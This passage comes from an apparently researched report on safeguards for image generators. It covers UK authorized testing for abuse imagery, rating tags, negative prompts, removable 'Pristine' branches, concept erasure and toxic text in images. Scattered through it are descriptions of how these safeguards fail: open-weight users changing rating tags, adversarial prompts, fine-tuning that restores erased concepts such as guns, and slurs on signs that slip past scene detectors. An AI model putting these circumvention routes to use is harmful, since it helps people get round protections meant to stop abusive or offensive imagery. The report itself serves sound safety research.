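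*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) lists detection without generation as an open problem, although it accepts that earlier work has shown it to be possible. It discusses abuse images together with non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), such as fake nude pictures of real adults. Such detection could let hosting sites scan files before publishing them, and let investigators decide which models to examine first without looking at harmful pictures. For intimate images of adults, the paper suggests combining these methods with research on recovering the identity of the person a model has learned to draw.

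### Authorized testing in the UK

Britain is taking a different approach by creating a legal way to test models directly. In November 2025, the UK government acknowledged in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that the law prevented companies from testing whether their models could produce abuse images, or exposed them to serious legal risk if they tried. Developers could not find out when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) adds that a tester could commit an offence by accidentally producing an illegal image. Most companies had therefore used indirect and imperfect methods, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

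The UK government's original bill would have allowed authorized tests only to investigate tools for generating child abuse images. In November 2025, the government proposed a broader power that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without consent. The bill became law on April 29, 2026, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* web page.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State create defences for people the government has authorized to test technology. They may investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool to produce prohibited material, or test whether a tool could be used that way. The second purpose matters most for ordinary developers because it covers general image models not designed for abuse.

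The section came into force on June 29, 2026, but an organization that produces an illegal picture during a test can't rely on the new defence until two steps are complete. The Secretary of State must first make regulations, and Parliament has to approve a draft of them. The government must then authorize the organization, but this doesn't require a vote.

The regulations may set conditions for testing and allow the government to suspend or withdraw an authorization and charge fees to cover its costs. They may also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, for an authorized tester to break the conditions. The government wanted to settle these details in regulations because AI changes quickly and the conditions will probably be technical. AISI plans to help the Home Office consult industry, child-safety organizations, police and academics about the safeguards.

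Few organizations are likely to qualify. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The section does not require developers to test their models. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the plan but said that testing should be mandatory.

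The same Act makes it an offence to create, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for generating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. This part was not yet in force in late August 2026. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence targets people who optimize models for abuse, rather than developers whose general models others misuse. Internet services that store users' files are exempt if they don't know that a file is such a tool and remove it promptly once they do. A site that used Gaussian probing might therefore have to decide how strong a warning counts as knowledge.

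Authorized testers could also check how well harmless stand-ins work. They could measure the success rates for a child wearing glasses and for the prohibited material on the same set of models. If the two rates rose and fell together, other researchers could use the stand-in with more confidence, without producing illegal pictures themselves. The testers would need to keep the number of pictures low, which would limit how precisely they could measure rare successes. Even if 300 attempts produced no prohibited picture, the true success rate could be as high as 1%.

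## Tags used as settings: image size in SDXL and content ratings in illustration models

Filters often delete many acceptable images along with the unwanted ones, as the child filter did. A developer can avoid this loss by keeping every image, training the model on each image together with its tag, and restricting which tag values can be used when the model is in use.

### Training with a tag

An ordinary text-to-image model learns P(image | caption), the distribution of images that go with a caption. A model trained with tags learns P(image | caption, tag). The denoising network gets one more input, the tag *s*, and the flow-matching loss becomes

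average of ‖ *f*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *p*, *s*) − (*ε* − *x*₀) ‖²

Suppose 30% of the training pictures captioned "a woman on a beach" are rated explicit and the rest general. A well-fitted model without tags will produce explicit pictures for about 30% of such prompts. A model with tags learns a separate distribution for each rating, so setting the tag to "general" should give only pictures like the other 70%. The explicit pictures come back if the tag varies as it did in the training data:

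P(image | caption) = Σₛ P(*s* | caption) × P(image | caption, *s*)

Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2025), in *MIRO*, trained a model this way on 16 million images, each with seven scores for qualities such as attractiveness and how well the picture fits its caption. They present the equation as an advantage because the model preserves the full variety of its data. For a developer who wants to keep a model within a domain, preserving that variety also means the model has learned whatever the data contains outside that domain.

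### Image size and cropping in SDXL

The clearest documented example is SDXL, which Stability AI released in 2023 as a successor to Stable Diffusion 2.1. Its tags concern picture quality, not forbidden content. Training at a given resolution normally requires images at least that large, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 had discarded every image with a side shorter than 512 pixels. Podell, English and colleagues (2023) calculated in *SDXL* that even a 256-pixel minimum would have removed 39% of their dataset. Enlarging the small images would have kept them in the dataset, but enlarged images are blurry, and the model would have learned to produce blurry pictures.

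The SDXL team enlarged the small images anyway and gave the network each image's original height and width. A program converts each number into a vector using waves of different frequencies, joins the two vectors, and adds the result to the timestep embedding, the vector that encodes the noise level. The network learns to associate small original sizes, such as 200 by 180 pixels, with blur.

At generation time, a user can set the size tag to 1,024 by 1,024 to get a sharp picture. The tag changes how detailed the picture looks, but not how many pixels it has. With the same prompt and starting noise, larger settings gave visibly better pictures, although the effect was less clear after the final round of fine-tuning.

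Podell and colleagues treated cropping the same way. Earlier Stable Diffusion models often drew cats with their heads cut off, because the training program cropped images at random to make them square. For SDXL, the program recorded how many pixels it had cut from the top and left of each image and passed these numbers to the network. When generating an image, setting both numbers to zero usually centres the subject, and other values imitate a crop.

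To test the size tag, the team trained three smaller models on ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels. The inception score in the last column measures how recognizable and varied the pictures are.

| Training images | Size tag | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with both sides at least 512 pixels | No | 43.84 | 110.64 |
| All | No | 39.76 | 211.50 |
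| All | Yes | 36.53 | 215.34 |

The first row overstates the harm done by deleting small images. Only 70,000 of ImageNet's 1.3 million images were large enough to keep, so that model lost about 95% of its data, whereas SDXL would have lost 39%. The other two models were both trained on the same full set of images, so the difference between them is better evidence that the tag itself helps.

### Side effects of setting a tag

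A tag can change more than the property it names. In *On Improved Conditioning Mechanisms and Pre-training Strategies for Diffusion Models*, Berrada, Astolfi and colleagues (2024) generated pictures from the same starting noise and prompt but with different size settings. Both the content and the sharpness of the pictures changed. The average difference was 0.33 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look that gives identical images a score of 0.

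The researchers, most of them at Meta, attributed this to interference between the size tag and the network's other inputs. They withheld the tag during the early denoising steps, when the composition takes shape, and phased it in as the details appeared. This reduced the difference to 0.04 without harming image quality. The same solution is unlikely to work for a content rating, which has to influence the composition.

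Limiting a tag to one value can also worsen a model's FID. When Berrada and colleagues varied the size setting as it varies in the training data, the original model's FID was 3.08. When they fixed it at 512 by 512, FID worsened to 4.48, and their improved model worsened by a similar amount. Some of this is unavoidable, because FID compares the output with the whole training set, and a fixed tag directs the model toward only one part of it.

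Dufour and colleagues found a trade-off between making pictures attractive and following the prompt. With all seven scores set to the maximum, their best model got 68 on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects in the right number, colour and position. Lowering the attractiveness score alone, to 0.625 of the maximum, raised the GenEval result to 75.

### Content ratings in illustration models

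Developers of anime and illustration models use tags to control explicit content. Many train on Danbooru, a public collection of more than 8 million images that its users have labelled in detail. The labels include a rating of general, sensitive, questionable or explicit. These developers keep images of every rating and put the rating in the caption, whereas Stability AI used LAION's unsafe score only as a cut-off for deleting images.

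In *Illustrious*, Park, Koh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned SDXL on 7.5 to 20 million images, depending on the version. They arranged each caption in a fixed order: the number of people, the characters' names, the rating, general tags, the artist, a quality label and the period. A caption might begin "1girl, hatsune miku, general, umbrella, rain". They recommend adding the rating "general" to a prompt as a simple way to avoid provocative pictures.

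Cagliostro Research Lab's *Animagine XL 4.0* (2025), another model based on SDXL, was trained on 8.4 million images. Its rating tags are "safe", "sensitive", "nsfw" (not safe for work) and "explicit", and the recommended prompt puts the rating after the character and series. However, the prompt in the developers' own sample code has no rating tag, so anyone who copies it will run the model with no rating set. Their recommended list of things to avoid names faults such as bad anatomy but not explicit content.

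Anima, a newer model from Circlestone Labs and Comfy Org, was trained on millions of anime images and about 800,000 other artistic images, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Anima*. Its developers warn that it may produce undesired content, especially from short prompts, and advise users to write detailed prompts that include safety tags.

### How a rating tag can fail

The experience of Park's team and Cagliostro shows several ways a prompt with the safest rating can still produce an explicit picture, but neither gives a figure for how often this happens.

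Developers often leave out some tags at random during training so that the model doesn't depend on seeing all of them. Park and colleagues found that this made the model occasionally produce provocative pictures. If an explicit picture loses its "explicit" tag, the model learns to associate such pictures with the harmless words that remain. The team therefore never dropped provocative tags, and reported that users could then avoid such content by leaving those tags out of their prompts or steering the model away from them. They also released versions with a further safety measure based on concept erasure, which suggests that they did not consider the rating tag sufficient for every use.

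Wrong tags have a similar effect. Suppose a collection has 600,000 general pictures and 200,000 explicit ones, and the labellers rate 5% of the explicit ones "general". Then 10,000 of the 610,000 pictures with that rating, or 1.6%, are explicit, and a model that fits its data well will produce explicit pictures at roughly that rate even when the tag is set to "general". A filter with the same error rate would leave the same 10,000 explicit pictures in the dataset, but the tagged model also learns from the other 190,000, so it can probably draw explicit pictures much better than the filtered model.

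Other tags can also affect the rating of the generated image. On image-sharing sites, explicit pictures often get high scores from users, so a model that learns quality labels from these scores may produce an explicit picture when prompted with "masterpiece". Park and colleagues noticed that scores varied between ratings and adjusted their labels. Cagliostro Research Lab also took the rating into account in the quality labels for *Animagine XL 3.1*, an earlier version of Animagine, but warns that the model may still produce unrequested explicit images.

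The prompt can also contradict the tag. If a user describes an explicit scene in detail and adds "general", the combination hardly occurs in the training data, so training does little to determine which part of the prompt will prevail. Friedrich and colleagues' experiment gives some indirect evidence, because detailed captions work much like tags, and contamination raised the unsafe rate only for adversarial prompts. A rating tag may likewise work well for people who want harmless pictures but do little to stop someone seeking explicit ones.

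Finally, how well a tag restricts output depends on who sets it. SDXL takes the image size as a separate input, so a hosted service could set it and prevent users from changing it. Illustrious and Animagine take the rating as a word in the prompt. A service could add "general" to every prompt, but it would also have to remove "explicit" and any other words that suggest it. With open weights, users set the tag themselves and can get restricted content by typing a different word, whereas restoring content that was filtered out of the training set takes some fine-tuning. A developer can reduce this weakness by using the tags to decide which of the model's parameters learn from restricted images, then removing those parameters before release.

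### Negative prompts

A negative prompt describes what a picture should not contain. It applies the same idea at generation time, using what the model learned about unwanted pictures to avoid producing them. Writing "no hats" in the main prompt is unreliable because models that connect language and images often handle negation badly.

The technique grew out of classifier-free guidance, a standard way to make pictures follow their prompts more closely. At each denoising step, the network makes one prediction with the user's prompt *p*⁺ and another with an empty prompt ∅. The system then exaggerates the difference:

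prediction = *f*(∅) + *λ* ( *f*(*p*⁺) − *f*(∅) )

The guidance scale *λ* is usually greater than 1; Cagliostro recommends 5 for Animagine XL 4.0. As *VSF* (2025) recounts, users discovered that they could replace the empty prompt with a description of something unwanted, *p*⁻:

prediction = *f*(*p*⁻) + *λ* ( *f*(*p*⁺) − *f*(*p*⁻) )

With *λ* = 5, this equals 5 *f*(*p*⁺) − 4 *f*(*p*⁻), so each step moves towards the prompt and away from the negative prompt. With *λ* = 1, the two *f*(*p*⁻) terms cancel and the negative prompt has no effect. Dufour and colleagues use the same formula with tags, putting the highest scores in place of *p*⁺ and the lowest in place of *p*⁻. Users of an illustration model can do this with ratings by putting "general" in the prompt and "explicit" in the negative prompt.

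It is hard to choose how strongly to steer. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, point out that a fixed strength can distort harmless details when the unwanted thing isn't there, yet still be too weak against an adversarial prompt. Their method estimates at each step whether the unwanted concept is appearing. In simplified form, the estimate is

‖ *f*(*p*⁺) − *f*(∅) ‖² − ‖ *f*(*p*⁺) − *f*(*p*⁻) ‖²

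This number is high when the prediction for the user's prompt is far from the prediction for an empty prompt but close to the one for the unwanted concept. For example, if the negative prompt is "nudity", the number should be low for a prompt asking for a lighthouse and high for a disguised request for a nude. The system leaves the prediction unchanged while the number is below a threshold, and otherwise steers it away from the unwanted concept in proportion to the excess. Choi and colleagues report that this reduced successful attacks while preserving harmless pictures, without further training.

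Negative prompts also depend on the model associating their words with the concept to be avoided. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that they stop working on models that developers have retrained to ignore the same words. Such a model may still be able to draw nudity in response to an indirect prompt, but using "nudity" as a negative prompt no longer steers it away effectively. The paper proposes searching each retrained model for an encoding that still produces the concept and using that as the negative prompt. Developers therefore can't assume that combining concept removal with negative prompts gives more protection than either alone.

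*Signed Rectified Flow* (2026) describes a method that trains two small adaptors for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on the same unsafe prompts, one to produce safe pictures and the other to produce the corresponding unsafe ones. During generation, the system follows the first and steers away from the second. This could prevent unsafe content that safe training alone leaves behind. But if a developer released both adaptors, a user could run the unsafe one by itself.

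### One model for several audiences

Tagging keeps material that a filter would delete, much of which is useful to someone. Park and colleagues kept comics and low-quality pictures, which other developers usually remove, because they wanted the model to understand a wider range of images. Tags can also make training more effective. Dufour and colleagues' model got 57 on GenEval when trained with scores, compared with 52 when trained on the same images without them.

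Tags also let one model have different limits for different users. A medical teacher may need accurate anatomical pictures that a parent would want to block for a child. A hosted service could choose the tag setting for each account, whereas a developer who filtered the training data would have to train two models or give both users the same restrictions.

In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) developed a version of this that they call "one model, many safety boundaries". They invented 1,000 users with different ages, religions and health conditions, and had a language model guess which kinds of content each would want to avoid. They trained an adaptor on pairs of safe and unsafe pictures. In a violent pair, the safe picture counts as the better one if the user wants to avoid violence, and the violent picture does if the user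 accepts it. The adaptor takes the user's profile as an extra input and adds about 6% to the generation time.

Lei and colleagues report stronger suppression for restrictive profiles and better-looking pictures for permissive ones. Real people may not want what a language model guesses from their age or religion, so a service would do better to ask them. The researchers also limited personalization to seven categories, including violence, sexuality and hate. They left out illegal content, copyright infringement and political content, which they think a model should suppress for everyone. A tag offers little benefit for material that no user should be able to generate, because a service would never switch it on.

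## Pristine Models: learning from restricted images in a part that can be removed

A tagged model keeps everything it learned from the restricted images. Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (*Pristine Models*, 2026) instead direct most of what a model learns about a restricted thing into one set of parameters, which the developer deletes before anyone uses the model.

The researchers, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Adobe, want to keep restricted images in the training set because only part of what a model learns from them is restricted. A photograph of a rifle on a beach shows what a rifle looks like, but also how low sun falls on metal, how a heavy object sits in sand and how a scene looks from ground level. Deleting the photograph removes this unrestricted information too.

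### Splitting the caption

The developer lists the restricted concepts before training and labels each image as permitted or restricted. A language model then splits each caption into two parts. One names the main subject of the image, and the other describes everything else, with "object" in place of the name. For example, "A brown Chihuahua standing on grass" becomes "A Chihuahua" and "A brown object standing on grass". The model splits captions of permitted and restricted images in the same way.

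One experiment included iguanas among the restricted things. The researchers' example caption describes a close-up of an iguana resting its head against a branch under overhead light. The caption is split into "A common iguana" and a description of an object with a scaly head and a spiky crest, in the same position and light. The description omits the animal's name but not its appearance, so a model could still learn from it to draw something very like an iguana.

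### Three branches, one of them removable

The two parts of the caption go to the network's attention layers, where the words influence the picture. In an ordinary attention layer, each region of the unfinished picture takes in information from the words most relevant to it. A Pristine Model replaces the layer with three parallel branches, each with its own parameters. The shared branch runs for every image and receives the description without the name. For a permitted image, the safe branch also runs and receives the name. For a restricted image, the unsafe branch receives the name instead. The layer then adds up the results:

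x ← x + Δx_shared + Δx_mode

Here x is the network's current representation of the picture, Δx_shared is the change made by the shared branch, and Δx_mode is the change made by the safe or unsafe branch, whichever is active.

The training loss is unchanged and does not force the model to separate the two kinds of knowledge. The researchers hypothesize that each branch will mostly learn what its own part of the caption describes. The layers outside attention have no separate branches and learn from every image, so they could retain some knowledge of restricted things.

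After training, the developer deletes the unsafe branch. A language model splits each user's prompt the same way it split the training captions, and the name of a restricted thing now goes to the safe branch, which never learned from pictures of it.

The researchers demonstrated the idea with handwritten digits. They permitted the digits 0 to 4, which were always thin in the training images, and restricted 5 to 9, which could be thin or thick. They rewrote "a thick digit 9" as "a digit 9" for the unsafe branch and "a thick digit" for the shared one. Without its unsafe branch, the model did not draw 5 to 9. It did draw thick versions of 0 to 4, although it had never trained on any, because it had learned thickness from the restricted digits.

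### Dogs permitted, everything else restricted

For a larger test, the researchers used the 1,000 classes of photographs in ImageNet. They permitted 131 classes, nearly all of them dogs and similar wild animals, and restricted the other 869, such as garbage trucks and ladybirds. They trained Pristine Models with two architectures, the U-Net from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a newer transformer called MMJiT. For comparison, they also trained ordinary models, some on all the images and others on only the permitted ones.

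| Architecture | Training | Restricted-class accuracy | Permitted-class accuracy | FID (lower is better) | VQAScore (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | All images | 0.67 | 0.82 | 7.92 | 0.68 |
| U-Net | Permitted only | 0.02 | 0.80 | 10.72 | 0.48 |
| U-Net | Pristine | 0.00 | 0.81 | 8.35 | 0.63 |
| MMJiT | All images | 0.56 | 0.83 | 6.68 | 0.79 |
| MMJiT | Permitted only | 0.00 | 0.79 | 8.23 | 0.63 |
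| MMJiT | Pristine | 0.00 | 0.91 | 7.32 | 0.75 |

Accuracy is the share of pictures in which a separate classifier recognized the requested class. The prompts asked for plain backgrounds so that the classifier couldn't guess from the scenery. FID and VQAScore cover only the permitted classes. VQAScore rates how well a picture matches its whole caption.

By this measure, the Pristine Models produced restricted content no more often than the models that had never trained on it. Their image quality was between that of the two ordinary models. Measured by FID, the U-Net recovered about 85% of the quality lost by training only on permitted images, and the transformer recovered about 60%.

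The Pristine transformer's additional parameters don't explain the improvement. It had 421 million parameters, compared with 260 million for the model trained only on permitted images. Enlarging that second model to 416 million parameters left its FID slightly worse, at 8.46.

When the researchers used the unsafe branch instead of the safe one, the models drew restricted things again, with accuracies of 0.42 and 0.62, and drew almost no permitted ones. The unsafe branch had therefore learned much of the restricted knowledge, as intended. A developer could keep the branch for selected users, but would then have to guard it as carefully as an unfiltered model.

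Something from the restricted images may remain even when accuracy is 0.00. Another measure estimates how much the generated pictures cover the variety in real photographs of restricted things. The Pristine Models scored 0.25 and 0.22, compared with 0.09 and 0.05 for training on permitted images only and about 0.8 for training on everything. Some of this overlap is intended, since the model is supposed to inherit backgrounds and lighting, but the measure can't separate these from traces of the restricted things.

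The researchers also asked for dogs made of materials such as bronze, moss and clay, which were common among the restricted classes but rare among the dogs. They scored the results by similarity to pictures from Qwen-Image, a larger model. The Pristine transformer scored 0.740, compared with 0.689 for a model trained only on permitted images and 0.771 for one trained on everything. What carries over depends on how the captions are split. In a test with the U-Net, the researchers moved the material into the caption for the removable unsafe branch, which then received "a bronze teapot" instead of "a teapot", and the score fell from 0.711 to 0.681.

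Dogs resemble one another, which makes the boundary between permitted and restricted images fairly clean, so the researchers also tried permitting 150 classes chosen at random. Training the transformer on permitted images alone now produced poor pictures, with an FID of 19.09, while the Pristine Model reached 9.46, close to the 8.67 from training on everything. But the Pristine Model drew the requested permitted class in only 39% of pictures, compared with 57% for training on everything. How much the method preserves evidently depends on which classes the developer permits.

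### Why hiding the name is not enough

Separate branches complicate training, so the researchers tested simpler designs on the transformer. The simplest was an ordinary model trained on all the images, but with restricted images paired only with descriptions that didn't name the restricted thing. When a prompt named a restricted thing, this model drew it in only 3% of pictures.

The researchers then described restricted things to the models without naming them, for example calling a ladybird a small, glossy red insect with black spots. The model trained with hidden names drew the right thing for 29.84% of these descriptions, compared with 40.21% for the model trained normally on everything and 6.20% for the Pristine Model.

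The model with hidden names received only a description of a ladybird, so it had to learn to produce a picture of one from that description. A Pristine Model's shared branch gets the same description, but the unsafe branch supplies part of the picture during training, and deleting that branch removes that part. With the U-Net, the Pristine Model's rate was 2.82%, almost the same as the 2.80% of a model that had never trained on restricted images. Classifier errors and composition may therefore account for most of the 2.82%.

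Another simple design added a removable module for restricted images without splitting the captions. It worked nearly as well, with an accuracy of 0.01 for restricted classes and 0.85 for permitted ones, compared with 0.00 and 0.91 for the Pristine Model. Swapping the entire attention layer, with no shared branch, lowered the permitted accuracy to 0.44. Splitting captions helps, but much of the suppression comes from having a removable part.

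Anyone running a downloaded model could skip the step that splits the prompt. The researchers tested this by sending the whole prompt, including the name, to the shared branch, and restricted accuracy rose only to 0.52%. They also tried two automated methods for writing adversarial prompts. The more successful one got the ordinary model to produce restricted things in 33.14% of attempts, compared with 3.91% for the Pristine Model and 1.73% for the model trained only on permitted images.

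### Twelve million web images

The researchers then used CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images. They restricted eleven categories. Six were things a developer might want to exclude: children, firearms, bladed weapons, copyrighted characters, famous artworks and landmarks. The other five were harmless test cases, such as dogs, jackets and jeans. They labelled the collection with a model that processes both images and text, which marked about 38% of it as restricted.

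A web image often has no single main subject, so the caption splitter numbers each restricted thing. A picture of a dog in a denim jacket in front of the Eiffel Tower would become "object 1 wearing object 2 in front of object 3", and the unsafe branch would receive a list of the objects. The shared description now covers most of the scene, so the researchers dropped the safe branch and sent permitted images through the shared branch alone. The finished model then needs no prompt splitting and no more computation than an ordinary one. Dropping the safe branch weakened the restriction slightly, raising restricted accuracy on ImageNet from 0.00% to 1.06%.

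| Training on CC12M | Restricted requests fulfilled | DPG-Bench (higher is better) | PRISM-Bench (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 29.06% | 84.21 | 5.59 |
| Permitted only | 0.11% | 79.30 | 4.79 |
| Pristine | 1.63% | 82.31 | 5.02 |

The first column of results comes from 2,695 requests for restricted things. The three models fulfilled about 783, 3 and 44 of them, respectively. The two benchmarks measure general image generation, and DPG-Bench does so with long, detailed prompts. The researchers removed the benchmark prompts that involved restricted things.

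The Pristine Model regained about 60% of the points lost on DPG-Bench but less than 30% of those lost on PRISM-Bench. The paper emphasizes the first result, but the gap between the two suggests that the model inherits some abilities much better than others.

The rate of 1.63% probably misses some borderline pictures, because the AI model that judged whether each picture showed the requested thing was told to say yes only if it was certain. The rate is also an average over eleven categories that can differ widely. On the copyrighted characters in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024), the Pristine Model's rate was 5.22%, against 1.17% for training on permitted images only and 33.03% for training on everything. The paper gives no separate figure for children, the category in which a few failures could matter most.

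Wrong labels explain little of the remaining 1.63% leakage. If the labelling model misses a restricted image, the shared branch trains on it with its full caption. But the model trained only on images labelled as permitted learned from the same mislabelled images, and it fulfilled just 0.11% of the requests. More of the leakage probably comes from the shared branch and the layers outside attention, which trained on all the restricted images.

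The method is no alternative to filtering for images that are illegal to possess.

### What it costs to filter out 38% of the images

Filtering CC12M down to its permitted images lowered the DPG-Bench score by almost five points, whereas Friedrich and colleagues removed 1.2% of their images without a measurable loss of quality. An obvious explanation is that the CC12M filter removed a larger share of the images.

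Having fewer images can't be the only explanation, because Friedrich's team also trained a model on a random eighth of its images and the quality scores barely changed. FID was 26.3 with 1 million images and 27.9 with 7.94 million. A random cut leaves some of every kind of picture, whereas the CC12M filter removed whole subjects, including children, dogs, jackets, suits and jeans, and presumably many ordinary pictures of people.

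The two studies also measured quality differently. In Sundara Rajan's examples, the model trained only on permitted images often drew the wrong number of things or had trouble combining them as the prompt asked. The detailed prompts in DPG-Bench can reveal such faults, but the measures Friedrich's team used may miss them.

The paper doesn't include a model trained on a random 62% of CC12M, which would show how much of the loss came from having fewer images and how much from losing particular subjects. Until someone makes that comparison, the two results are best read as describing different situations. Removing a small share of explicit pictures does little damage, so a developer who does only that has little reason to adopt a more complicated design. Removing several common subjects can do noticeable damage. Many developers would also remove less than 38% of the images, since the restricted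 subjects included jeans, which few will want to ban.

### Removing a concept after training

The main practical limit of Pristine Models is that the developer must know the restricted concepts before training. If an artist objects to imitations after the model's release, the developer would have to label the images again and retrain. Concept erasure, also called unlearning, takes less compute because it starts from the finished model.

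One method builds the steering of a negative prompt into the model's parameters. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, keep a frozen copy of the original model, *f*₀, and fine-tune a second copy. When the prompt is the unwanted concept *c*, the second copy learns to predict

*f*₀(∅) − *η* ( *f*₀(*c*) − *f*₀(∅) )

where ∅ is an empty prompt and *η* sets the strength. If *c* is "Van Gogh", the original model's prediction moves the picture towards Van Gogh's style, and the new one moves it away. The fine-tuning takes 1,000 steps and needs a short description of the concept but no images.

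The researchers contrasted this with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on filtered data and could still produce nudity. They gave 4,703 test prompts to version 2.0 and to version 1.4, whose training data was less strictly filtered. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 417 pictures from version 2.0 and 796 from version 1.4.

A faster method replaces fine-tuning with a single calculation. Attention layers multiply the encoded words of a prompt by a matrix *W*₀. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace it with the matrix *W* that minimizes

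Σᵢ ‖ *W* *c*ᵢ − *W*₀ *c*ᵢ\* ‖² + Σⱼ ‖ *W* *c*ⱼ − *W*₀ *c*ⱼ ‖²

The first sum runs over the concepts to erase and gives each one the output of a harmless substitute *c*ᵢ\*, such as "art" for an artist's name. The second sum keeps the output for other concepts close to the original. A formula gives the solution directly, and the edit takes less than a minute.

This works well for short lists. FID was 15.1 with 100 artists erased, compared with 14.5 for the original model, but rose to 72.4 with 500. In *Forget Many, Forget Right*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute such damage to edits that conflict with each other or also alter similar concepts. Their method, which erases 50 concepts in two minutes, weakens changes in directions where many concepts overlap and concentrates on the parameters that best distinguish restricted prompts from neutral ones.

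Many of these techniques were designed for U-Nets. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) presents one for newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. The method replaces the layer that passes the encoded prompt to the image generator. The new layer is trained to represent concepts as separate features, so a developer can switch off those for an unwanted concept. Kumar and colleagues say the change persists even if users have the parameters, because the new layer is part of the model. But the original versions of these models are already public, so a user could copy the old layer back.

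Comparisons of erasure methods have not found a method that is clearly best. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* tested methods on 33 concepts, and none did best on every criterion. In *eval-unlearn*, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) tested twelve methods for removing nudity, using the same tests for each, and found marked trade-offs between removal and image quality.

Sundara Rajan's team tried four existing methods on the U-Net trained on all of ImageNet, with the 869 restricted classes as the concepts to remove. Unified Concept Editing gave the best balance, reducing restricted accuracy to 0.07 and keeping permitted accuracy at 0.79, but FID worsened from 7.92 to 12.43 and VQAScore fell from 0.68 to 0.31. The other three methods, including Deng's, left restricted accuracy between 0.24 and 0.30. The Pristine Model did much better overall, but Unified Concept Editing had already damaged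 a model in its developers' own test with far fewer than 869 concepts. The comparison is good evidence for planning ahead when the list is long, but not for training a new model to remove one artist.

The researchers also tried adding the branches later, by putting them into the transformer that had trained on everything and retraining it on the original data. Restricted accuracy again fell to 0.00, but the pictures still covered 0.54 of the variety in real restricted photographs, compared with 0.22 when the branches were there from the start.

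### Fine-tuning can bring erased concepts back

Harmless fine-tuning can undo erasure, as it can other safety measures. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) calls this effect concept resurgence. In 2023, Gandikota and Materzyńska's team had argued that users couldn't circumvent erasure even if they had the model's parameters.

In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from Stable Diffusion with several methods, then fine-tuned the models on four pictures of a dog, as a pet owner might. With the 2023 fine-tuning method, the basic success rate for generating a gun rose from 2% to 24%. The success rate of one adversarial attack rose from 20% to 51%, though another attack became less effective.

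Li and colleagues found that some parts of the attention layers change little during fine-tuning, and that erasure lasts longer if it leaves those parts alone. With their method, the basic success rate rose only from 0% to 6%. They acknowledge that neither their technique nor other erasure methods can guarantee protection if someone fine-tunes the model on pictures of the erased concept itself.

Sundara Rajan and colleagues report no test of fine-tuning the model after the unsafe branch is deleted. Deletion may well hold up better than erasure, because it removes the parameters from the model. In language models, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that deleting modules trained on subjects such as virology held up against later fine-tuning about as well as filtering the data did. But fine-tuning can quickly teach an image model what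 a filter kept out of its training data, and a Pristine Model might need even less fine-tuning, since its shared branch has already learned from the scenes in which the restricted things appeared.

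## Pictures that carry text or solve tasks: outputs outside the intended use

The restricted concepts in the Pristine Models experiments were all things a picture can show, such as firearms or landmarks. But a picture can also contain text or solve a task for the user, such as marking the way out of a maze. A filter for forbidden scenes may allow a picture of a panda holding a sign, whatever words are on the sign.

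### Offensive words on harmless objects

Early diffusion models could hardly write legible text in images. Newer ones spell much better, largely because they use several text encoders or a large language model as the encoder. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic et al., 2025) tested whether such models would write slurs, insults and sexually explicit terms. Four diffusion models (Stable Diffusion 3, SDXL, DeepFloyd IF and Flux) did so easily, as did Infinity, which builds up an image at increasing resolutions instead of removing noise.

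The researchers turned their test into a public benchmark, ToxicBench. They took 2,954 English slurs from two public lists and kept the 437 that Detoxify, a classifier for toxic text, scored above 0.9. They put each word into 218 prompt templates, such as one describing a little panda holding a sign with the word on it. They used 337 of the words for training and reserved the other 100 for testing, so defences are tested on words that were not used to train them. The test set has 21,800 prompts.

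To check a picture, a text-recognition program extracts the writing and Detoxify scores it. The researchers compared this with two detectors built for unsafe scenes. The table gives the share of pictures from offensive prompts that each one flagged:

| Model | Multiheaded Detector (scenes) | Stable Diffusion's safety filter (scenes) | Text recognition and Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | 16.2% | 46.5% | 90.8% |
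| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14.0% | 33.2% | 76.4% |
| Infinity | 9.7% | 31.2% | 64.8% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| SDXL | 6.6% | 27.5% | 49.7% |

Both scene detectors missed more than half of the pictures from every model. Stable Diffusion's filter was the better of the two, probably because it uses CLIP, which learned to read some text during training. Text recognition worked best, but it can miss a misspelled word that people still recognize. Some of the misses may be harmless, since a model that spells badly will sometimes produce no legible slur. The figures don't separate these cases from real failures.

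Checking the prompt may be easier, since Detoxify flagged all of the words in the prompts. But the researchers had used Detoxify to choose those words, so the test can't show how many other slurs a prompt check would miss. A phrase's meaning can also depend on the picture around it. On a hospital sign, "yellow fever" names a disease, but next to people of a particular ethnicity it can become an offensive sexual remark.

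### Defences that damage ordinary text

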